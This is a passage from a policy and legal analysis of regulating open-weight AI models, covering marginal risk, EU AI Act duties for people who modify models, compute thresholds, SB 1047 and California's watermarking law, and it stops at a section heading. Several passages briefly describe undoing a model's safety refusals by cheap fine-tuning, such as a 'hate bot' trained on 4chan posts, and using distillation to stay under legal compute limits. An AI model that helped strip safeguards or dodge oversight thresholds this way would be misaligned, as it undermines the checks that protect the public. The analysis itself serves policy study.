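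These are good reasons not to keep all powerful models secret, but a duty on publishers need not require secrecy. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training could test its model, report the results and still publish. Even the signatories of the July 2026 industry letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations, asked for targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions. How much a testing duty would reduce the benefits of open models is hard to estimate, because Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

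### Marginal risk

If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding it prevents very little. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a way to assess how much risk open models add, based on threat modelling in computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, how, and what defences are already in place. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then establishes how much of this harm occurs without open models and which defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, judges how easily society could defend against the added harm, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse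 against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. On their own, those six studies did not show that open models added risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

They then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated tools that find weaknesses in software, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images made without consent, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, run them on a phone or laptop, and easily get round any safeguards.

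The cybersecurity judgement looks weaker now than when it was made. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious users.

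The evidence on weapons has also changed. In 2024 NTIA's *Public Safety* stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, though it warned that future ones might. OpenAI's near-expert test scores came the following year. The test covered practical troubleshooting, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case relied on the practical steps being the hard part. However, a good score does not prove that a model could help someone build a weapon.

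Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which moves. Casper and colleagues put open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a publisher can usually point to an existing model that is nearly as capable as its own. Suppose that each new model raises the risk of some harm by 5 percent compared with the one before. Every publisher can truthfully report a small increase, yet after ten releases the risk is

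1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, an increase of 63 percent.

To expose this kind of drift, Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which one they use. Competition can make the drift worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) reports that some companies' safety policies let them weaken safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

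The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes that companies or regulators first set a fixed limit on tolerable risk, then compare each release with it. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) argues that restricting open models could weaken cyber defence, and notes that people were already calling such models extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The point about defence is serious, but the false alarm over GPT-2 is weaker evidence because today's models can do things that GPT-2 could not.

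Closed models are not perfectly safe either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than 20 cents to undo the safety training of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's API. OpenAI can at least monitor or withdraw that service.

### Two analogies: a chemical and encryption code

The first two premises fit a general-purpose chemical like hydrogen peroxide well. People use it to disinfect surfaces and bleach hair, but some have used it to make explosives, and nobody expects the manufacturer to be responsible for how every bottle is used. However, the law also restricts peroxide before anyone misuses it. EU rules on explosives precursors generally keep strong solutions from the general public and require sellers to report suspicious purchases. These rules apply at the point of supply and depend on how dangerous the product could be, so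 the analogy gives less support to purely use-based regulation than it first seems to.

The comparison to a bottle also fails because weights never run out, and people can copy them without going back to the publisher. Each new bottle has to come from a seller who can look at the buyer.

Gomes writes that weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and failed, largely because people could copy published code. An attempt to stop people sharing weights that are already public would probably fail for the same reason.

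The comparison with encryption is much less convincing for an unreleased model. A competent programmer can write encryption software from a published description of the method, so there was never a single source to control. Training a highly capable model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, as Harris notes, and few organisations can do it. In that respect an unreleased model is more like a centrifuge. Encryption is also much less useful to a criminal, since it can hide messages about an attack but cannot help to plan one.

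Harris prefers a comparison with nuclear weapons, which are worth keeping in as few hands as possible even if nobody can abolish them. This comparison has the opposite fault because, unlike nuclear weapons, AI models have ordinary uses such as summarising medical notes.

### Which harms the argument covers

The argument for regulating use works best when an identifiable organisation makes decisions about people in a setting it understands. Hiring is the clearest case, and credit scoring and school admissions are similar. The deployer has records and something to lose, and a court can order compensation or a fresh decision. The model's developer could have done little to prevent the harm, so a duty on the publisher would add cost for little gain.

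The argument for regulating use only partly fits fraud and phishing. The harm depends on use, and weakening the model would hurt honest users far more than criminals, who have other ways to write an email. But criminals will ignore any legal duty placed on deployers, so most of the protection has to come from email filters, banks and the police.

Sexual images of real people fit the argument for regulating use less well, because open models clearly added to the harm and many of the users act privately. The same is true of child sexual abuse material, for which modified open image models have become the most common AI tools, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Developers can act against both by cleaning the training data, which deployers cannot do.

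The argument fails for catastrophic harms that a small group could cause, such as an engineered pandemic or a crippling attack on a power grid. Punishing the culprits would not undo the damage, and a fine for misusing an AI system is unlikely to deter people prepared to cause it. Only the developer could have tested the model and decided not to release it.

The argument is also weak for dangers that nobody has foreseen, which Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot assess. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that rules about either models or uses would address the most worrying risks of frontier AI. It proposes regulating the large developers as companies, much as American law regulates insurers.

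## Who is responsible after the weights are modified

Defenders of use-based rules want legal duties to depend on what each party knows and controls. Once someone modifies a model, that knowledge and control are split among several parties. In the hiring example, the developer knows how it trained the original weights, but not that a consultancy later fine-tuned them on CVs. The consultancy knows what it added, but little about what the model had already learned. The vendor may know only that the file it downloaded ranks candidates well.

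The AI Act has separate rules for a company that builds a system from weights, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use, and anyone who modifies a general-purpose model. A single company can fall under all three.

### Building a system from bare weights

The vendor is the ranking tool's first provider, because the weights were not an AI system until the vendor added an interface. Its duties cover the whole tool, whether a fault comes from the original training, the consultancy's fine-tuning or the vendor's own code. From December 2027 it must manage risks, keep technical documentation, and meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight.

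Occasionally, a company in the vendor's position takes on the duties for the model too. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that brings a model into the EU as part of a product counts as the model's provider if the developer first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out any distribution or use within the EU.

### Repurposing someone else's system

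Article 25 applies to systems that are already on the market or in service. In the July 2026 wording, which the Commission reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- (a) puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- (b) substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
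- (c) changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Point (c) matters most for general-purpose tools. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, describes a firm that licenses a chat system and uses it through an API. The firm's software sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm has not altered the chat system, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose.

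Casual use is harder to classify. Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general AI assistant, and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience but still ranks the candidates by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether the employer is now a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, takes the stricter view that a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if a person checks the result. That view is easier to defend for screening, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, than for summarising, which may only prepare for a human decision.

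The outcome also depends on what the first provider said about its system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a chat application advertised as suitable for any use is already high-risk. An employer who screens job candidates with it has not made it high-risk, so point (c) does not apply and the application's publisher remains the provider. If the publisher had consistently excluded hiring, the employer would become the provider. A few sentences on a project page could therefore shift all the high-risk duties of a provider from the publisher to the employer.

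Point (b) concerns changes to a system that is already high-risk. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. CERRE imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion. The retailer also feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes would probably be substantial.

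It is less clear whether the retailer would substantially modify the tool by making smaller changes, such as using it for all vacancies, retraining it on the last twelve months of applications, or lowering the score needed to reach the shortlist. Any of these could affect which candidates get an interview. Such changes are less likely to count as substantial if the vendor describes them in its initial assessment, so the vendor partly decides in advance how much a customer can alter before taking over the vendor's duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that deployers have some choice too, because they might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and then argue that they had not substantially modified it, even if the effect was the same.

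### The one-third test for models

None of these rules covers the consultancy, which published a model and not a system. The Act recognises in recital 97 that people may modify general-purpose models into new ones, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission gave its answer in the 2025 guidelines: only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test for such a change is

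C_mod > C_orig ÷ 3

where C_mod is the training compute used for the modification and C_orig is the training compute of the original model.

Llama 3.1 405B is an old model, but a convenient example because Meta published its training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The line for anyone modifying it is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

Fine-tuning the whole model on one billion tokens, the equivalent of several thousand books, takes

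6 × (405 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP,

which is about 5,200 times less. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out and the test comes down to the amount of text. A modifier becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means about 5.2 trillion tokens.

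When a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | One-third line | Fallback line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 70-billion-parameter model in the hiring example | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

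The fallback threshold can be far lower than the one based on the developer's actual training run. If the developer in the hiring example had not disclosed details of that run, a modifier would reach the fallback threshold at about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The consultancy used 100 million, which is below both thresholds.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number of FLOP would have covered light changes to large models and missed heavy changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold now, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

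The test applies only to modifications by outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. A developer therefore cannot avoid its duties by paying a contractor to do the fine-tuning. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them made the modification, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

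When independent companies split the training, the resulting model may pass the threshold for systemic risk without either company counting as its provider. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's consultation document included a second test, under which a modifier would also have become a provider if its training took the combined total above 10^25 FLOP for the first time. The final guidelines omit this test. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But the second company used only 22 percent of the original compute, so it is not the provider under the one-third test, and the first company did not make this version. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

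### What a new model provider must do

A modifier whose changes pass the threshold has lighter duties than the original developer. Under recital 109, it documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. It must also appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. If it publishes the modified weights under a qualifying open licence, Article 53(2) should remove the documentation duties, leaving little beyond the copyright policy and the summary.

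If the original model was classed as having systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

A company that modifies a model only for internal use can often avoid becoming a provider. Recital 97 exempts internal processes unless they are essential to a product or service for others, affect people's rights, or involve a model with systemic risk. CERRE points out that these conditions are vague. A model first used internally may gradually start supporting a service that customers depend on.

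### How much a cheap modification can change

The one-third test assumes that a large change in a model takes a large amount of compute, but there is plenty of evidence against this. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research on techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning it, teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose between several draft answers. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

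If a modifier achieved a fivefold gain with the 70-billion-parameter model, it would perform on the relevant tasks as if it had taken 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about three times the systemic-risk threshold, but its recorded training compute would barely change. These gains apply to particular benchmarks, and a model that improves at mathematics may be no better at anything dangerous. Still, the example shows that recorded compute tracks ability only loosely after release.

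In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists distillation among the techniques that let developers raise capability while staying under legal limits on compute. The Commission's guidelines do not require developers to include the compute used to train the teacher in the student's total.

A small modification can also make a model behave worse without making it more capable. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, and Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. Their main example is a "hate bot", which an organisation makes by fine-tuning a general-purpose model with systemic risk on posts from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. If only original developers can be model providers, nobody has to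 assess the hate bot's risks. The modifier has no duties as a model provider, the original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply to an ordinary chatbot.

The Commission can reasonably defend its high threshold. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modifications of others. Treating every uploader as a provider would create a lot of paperwork for hobbyists and small firms, with little benefit for most models. If the base model had no systemic risk, the hate bot's creator would, as a provider, have to describe their training data and adopt a copyright policy, but could keep running the bot. The one-third test does the most harm when the base model has systemic risk, because anyone who became a provider by modifying it would have to evaluate the model and reduce the danger.

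### Who answers for a cheap modification

The original developer of a model with systemic risk is probably partly responsible for modified versions. The European Commission gives duties to large-scale modifiers because, it argues, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such heavy modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of lighter modifications and should consider them in its own assessment before release. OpenAI made a similar assessment when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes before publishing it. The developer of a model below the systemic-risk threshold has no such duty.

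The use rules deal with many of the remaining cases. Suppose the consultancy's fine-tuning data came from an employer that had mostly hired men, and the modified model ranks women lower. The consultancy is not a model provider. But the vendor has to ensure that its ranking tool meets the high-risk requirements, which requires testing for this sort of bias, whatever its source. If the vendor finds the fault, it can choose another model. The one-third test does not matter much here because the Act puts the duty on a company that can prevent the harm.

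The hate bot is different because general conversation is not a listed high-risk use. Its operator has few duties under the Act beyond the transparency rules of Article 50. The same applies to the operator of a model fine-tuned to write malicious software or explain how to make a weapon, since neither is a listed high-risk use. Criminal law may punish the person who commits the attack, but nobody has to assess the modified model beforehand. Lawmakers needed a specific amendment to cover one harm of this kind, through the July 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images without consent.

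Rules on use therefore make up for the high model threshold only where the harm happens in a listed or prohibited use. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, also warns that the Act's treatment of fine-tuning and of open-source models may create loopholes.

### What the first provider must hand over

When Article 25(1) makes someone else the provider of a system, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system. The new provider must then show that a product it did not design meets the high-risk requirements, so Article 25(2) obliges the first provider to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. In June 2026 CERRE complained that the extent of this duty was still undefined.

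The text as amended in July, available from the AI Act Service Desk, is more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must hand over technical documentation detailed enough to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The first provider may still protect its trade secrets.

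A first provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The statement is easy to make, so any well-advised publisher of a general-purpose system will make it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, consistently excluding high-risk uses also keeps the publisher's own system from being high-risk. An employer that turns the system into a high-risk one despite the statement becomes its provider and has no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs. If the system is open-source, the employer can run its own tests, but it cannot reconstruct how the developer selected the training data.

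This may be what the legislature wanted, since it discourages people from using unsuitable systems for hiring or credit. It does little for job applicants if employers use those systems anyway. CERRE also asks where the statement must appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards, and the Act doesn't settle either question. The Act also doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider may never find out that it has a duty to cooperate.

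Article 25(2) covers only *systems*. The vendor in the hiring example built its tool from bare weights, so there was no earlier system or first provider to ask. It has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it to set out the necessary information and assistance in a written agreement. The July amendment added "AI model" to the list of parts. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from this exemption.

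Under Article 53(2), a developer who publishes a qualifying open model does not have to prepare documentation for the companies that build on it. But if one of those companies makes a hiring tool, Article 25(4) appears to require a written agreement between the developer and the company about the information the company needs. The developer may not know that the company exists.

On the wording, the better reading is that Article 53(2) and Article 25(4) both apply. An open developer need not write documentation for everybody, but owes an agreement to a provider of a high-risk system that uses its model. Even if Article 53(2) is the more specific rule, it lifts only the duties it names, and the duty in Article 25(4) is not one of them. Posting a file for the whole world also seems to count as "supplying" it. Otherwise publishers of open-source tools would not be suppliers either, and would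 not have needed an exemption.

This makes some sense because the provider of a hiring tool needs to know more about a model than it can learn from the weights and architecture, but it works poorly in practice. The developer of a popular open model could face requests from hundreds of vendors, and a vendor whose request goes unanswered cannot comply on its own. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers, and a standard agreement that developers could post beside their weights would help. A provider's statement against high-risk use can end its duty under Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) contains no such exception, and CERRE also finds it unclear whether the provider might still have duties under that paragraph.

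Article 25(4) applies to whoever "supplies" a model, not only to its legal provider. The consultancy's fine-tuning was too light to give it the duties of a model provider, but it may still need a written agreement with the vendor.

### SB 1047 and the original developer

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have left much more of the responsibility with the original developer. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage.

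This duty extended to derivatives, namely unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, California's compute threshold is 30 percent of the original compute, close to the Commission's 33 percent. Below the threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified model in California, whereas in the EU usually no one becomes responsible for the modification as a model provider.

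If a developer's duty extends to derivatives of its model, it has a reason to test how easily others could make the model dangerous before it releases the weights. But reasonable care is hard to define when anyone can train the model on anything, and a cautious company might respond by keeping its weights private. The bill made some allowance for open developers, since it required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Its reach was also narrow. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen well below the compute threshold.

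Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it would have imposed strict standards on even basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

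Newsom's second objection is essentially the case for a use-based trigger. His first is weaker than it looks as a criticism of this bill, because the bill would have covered a specialised model made by lightly fine-tuning a very large one. But the bill would have missed a dangerous small model trained from scratch.

### The modifier as manufacturer

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses modification through the injured person's right to compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

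Hacker and Holweg explain that, under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model to summarise medical notes and sells it to hospitals. Unlike the original, the modified model tends to leave out allergies, and a patient is injured as a result. If the fine-tuning was a substantial modification, the patient can claim against the company. The company can escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part of the product that its modification did not affect.

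Liability depends largely on which modifications count as substantial. The directive first defers to any threshold in product safety law. Where there is none, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the directive to use the same concept, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. That would be simpler, but courts should not adopt the one-third test as the common standard, because nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model would then escape liability for it. The amount of compute used in fine-tuning does not determine whether a patient is injured, and the Commission's guidelines state that they do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability".

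The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model and uploads it is therefore not liable under the directive. A company that builds the volunteer's model into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product, including defects in the model. A business that publishes free weights to attract paying customers would probably struggle to show that it did so outside a commercial activity.

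These rules do not help an applicant whom the hiring tool unfairly ranks last, because the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and the loss or corruption of their data. Discrimination and defamation fall under other law, mostly national. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Hacker and Holweg note that claimants under national law usually must prove fault, which can be very difficult when several companies contributed to a system. Discrimination law is an exception because it imposes strict liability, but the relevant EU directives date from the 2000s and do not specify how to divide responsibility between a developer, a modifier and an employer.

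### Proposals for regulating modifiers

CERRE proposes the least change. It wants the AI Office to publish criteria for substantial modifications, with lists of changes that do and do not count, much as EU guidance already does for software in medical devices. Routine updates would not count, but CERRE suggests that providers might periodically check whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one. The Commission could usefully apply the same cumulative check to models. If five companies in turn each add 20 percent of the original compute, the final version has had twice the original model's training compute, but no company has crossed the one-third threshold.

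Hacker and Holweg would keep that compute threshold but also require modifiers to do "consequence scanning", which means systematically assessing who might be affected by the change and how badly. A modifier that found a major new risk would become a provider, however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on a manufacturer's well-kept technical records would normally pass this test, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The test also covers changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of documents. That might raise concern if the documents were a nuclear regulator's files, but not if they were an ordinary company archive.

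This follows the risk more closely than compute does, but with less certainty. Modifiers judge their own work, and the people most likely to create a dangerous model are the least likely to report it. To ease the burden on honest firms, Hacker and Holweg propose intermediate duties. A substantial modification would require a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while a minor one would require only an internal analysis and some documentation.

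They also suggest deciding who caused a harm by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model marks down women's CVs, the fine-tuning caused the bias. If both do, the original developer is responsible, and if the fine-tuning made an existing bias worse, the developer and the modifier may share liability. For closed models, they propose a voluntary repository of original versions to make such comparisons possible. The comparison is easier with open weights because anyone can download the original, provided someone recorded which version the modifier used.

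Comparing the outputs of the original and modified models works less well for safeguards. If the original refuses to help with an attack and someone has trained the modified version to comply, the comparison will always suggest that the original developer is not at fault, even if the developer released the model knowing that anyone could remove the refusals in an afternoon.

Williams and colleagues place more responsibility on the original developer. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and a legal duty for original developers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. They concede that many possible measures, such as vetting customers or cutting off those who misuse a model, are impractical once the weights are public. They would regulate modifiers directly only if these steps proved insufficient. They found surprisingly few verified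 cases of a modification causing concrete harm, and suggest this may be because causation is hard to prove.

The regime they sketch would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already regulates. It would cover modifiers who knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way, or who have other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to dangerous uses, or a large amount of compute. These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it.

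Williams and colleagues mention 10 percent of the threshold that brings original models under regulation as a possible starting point for "a large amount". With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, or about 410 billion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. This is roughly a thirteenth of what the Commission's test allows, but about 400 times the billion-token example. Even this stricter compute threshold would therefore cover few modifiers. The proposal would rely mostly on the condition about safeguards, which depends on what the modifier did and knew. That condition would cover someone who deliberately strips out a regulated model's refusals with a few hours of training, but not a consultancy that teaches the same model to read CVs.

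## Passing duties down through licences and download sites

A rule against removing a model's safeguards, such as the one Williams and colleagues sketch, is hard to enforce against people who modify models anonymously. The publisher who chose the licence and the platform that hosts the files are much easier to find, and California has tried to pass duties down through both. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of image, video and audio generators to mark their systems' output, and lawmakers also had to account for people who switch the marks off. The legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 through AB 853 and rewrote much of it in September 2026 through SB 1000.

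### The revocation rule of 2024

The original Act covered anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, these providers had to embed a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio their systems created. This is hidden data that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Providers also had to offer a free tool for reading it.

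Because hidden data does little good if a licensee can turn it off, the Act required providers to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. A provider who knew that a licensee had removed this ability had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The state Attorney General or city or county lawyers could seek an injunction against a licensee who kept using it.

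A company that offers an image generator through an API can comply easily because it can cut off a customer in minutes. The publisher of an open model can't cut off users this way. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, gives everyone who receives a copy a perpetual, irrevocable copyright licence that includes the right to modify the work. Someone who deletes the marking code is doing what the licence allows, so the publisher has no breach to act on and can't legally revoke the licence. To comply with the Act, the publisher would have had to choose a different licence at the start or keep the weights private.

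### Whether open licences really conflicted with the law

In June 2026, while the legislature was considering SB 1000, GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. The draft still required providers to terminate a non-compliant licensee's authorisation, now within 72 hours, and also required them to write that power into the licence. The four companies objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, and that this is why developers can safely build on one another's code. They added that revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

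Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, disagreed sharply. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argued that the widely used AI systems are not free software, since they run on secret code on company servers, and that GitHub had not named a single system whose distribution the law would prevent. Kühn also argued that permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms. The GPL, a "copyleft" licence that makes people share modified versions on the same terms, already ends automatically when somebody violates it. Version 3 also forbids people to pass the software on if they cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation.

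The first point is fair for closed services but not for all image models. In 2024, Black Forest Labs released the weights of its image model FLUX.1 [schnell] under Apache 2.0. Even if weights without training code and data are not free software, as Kühn might argue, an Apache licence on weights is as irrevocable as one on code.

The argument about added terms is weaker. In a reply to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), one critic pointed out that a licence that restricts how people modify software is no longer an open-source licence. A publisher may add such a term, but its model is then not open source. The GPL argument has a similar problem. Removing a watermark does not violate the GPL, so it does not trigger automatic termination. The clause about conflicting obligations resolves the conflict by stopping distribution altogether, which is more or less what GitHub and the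 others feared.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works on video evidence, found Kühn's legal analysis persuasive and gave a more practical reason for keeping termination. In its experience, provenance data mostly disappears after the AI system creates the content, when a licensee strips it out or an intermediary reprocesses the file. It called termination "the only tool available" against a licensee who keeps operating an unmarked system. This was often true under the million-user threshold, because few people who modified a model would have counted as providers themselves. For the same reason, GitHub's claim that the law already covered modifiers was mostly wrong at the time.

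### The rule enacted in September 2026

The legislature kept the aim but dropped compulsory revocation. Some commentary still describes the earlier drafts, but under the final text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters (2026), providers no longer have to put any particular term in a licence. The Act now sets out this procedure:

1. When a provider licenses its system, it notifies the licensee of the licensee's obligations under the Act.
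2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours from the discovery either to terminate the licensee's authorisation or to send a notice. The notice must tell the licensee about the non-compliance and about the report to the Attorney General that may follow.
3. A licensee who receives the notice must bring the system into compliance or stop using it and making it available, including any copies or modified versions. It must report which it did within 96 hours.
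4. If the provider receives no report, or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General.

The two parties' time limits add up to at most 168 hours (72 + 96), or seven days, from the provider's discovery to the licensee's deadline. The Act sets no deadline for the report to the Attorney General. It also states that providers do not have to monitor or investigate what licensees do.

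The licensee's duty to stop comes from the statute, so it applies even though the licence still permits the modification. The publisher of an Apache-licensed model can therefore send a notice without changing the licence, which largely removes the conflict with open licences.

Termination is now the weaker option. SB 1000 deleted the rule that a licensee must stop using the system after revocation, along with the provision for injunctions against licensees who continue. The new duty to fix the system or stop applies to a licensee who "receives a notice". A provider that terminates the licence without sending a notice therefore seems to have only its rights as licensor to rely on, and it has none under an irrevocable licence.

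The procedure depends on the publisher finding out who the licensee is. A publisher might recognise its model on a hosting platform, with the marking code removed, uploaded by an account called "pixelfox92". The Act does not define "identifiable", so it's unclear whether an account name is enough, although the publisher could probably deliver a notice through the platform. The publisher will usually not find out about someone who downloads the model and modifies it at home.

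SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers any person who creates, codes or otherwise produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student who fine-tunes an image model and posts the result for download is probably a provider, who must embed disclosures and offer a tool for checking them. The student may direct users to somebody else's tool only if it is accessible through the system's user interface, and a file of weights has no user interface.

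This change does more than the notice procedure to hold modifiers responsible, because anyone who publicly offers a modified system now has the provider's duties directly. The industry group TechNet had asked for something similar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), TechNet complained that the June draft left developers to police their customers.

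The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a provider but not for someone who is only a licensee. A design studio that ignores a notice and keeps using an unmarked model internally might owe $5,000. If it offers the same model to the public for 30 days, it could owe $150,000 (30 × $5,000).

### What a download site may not "knowingly" offer

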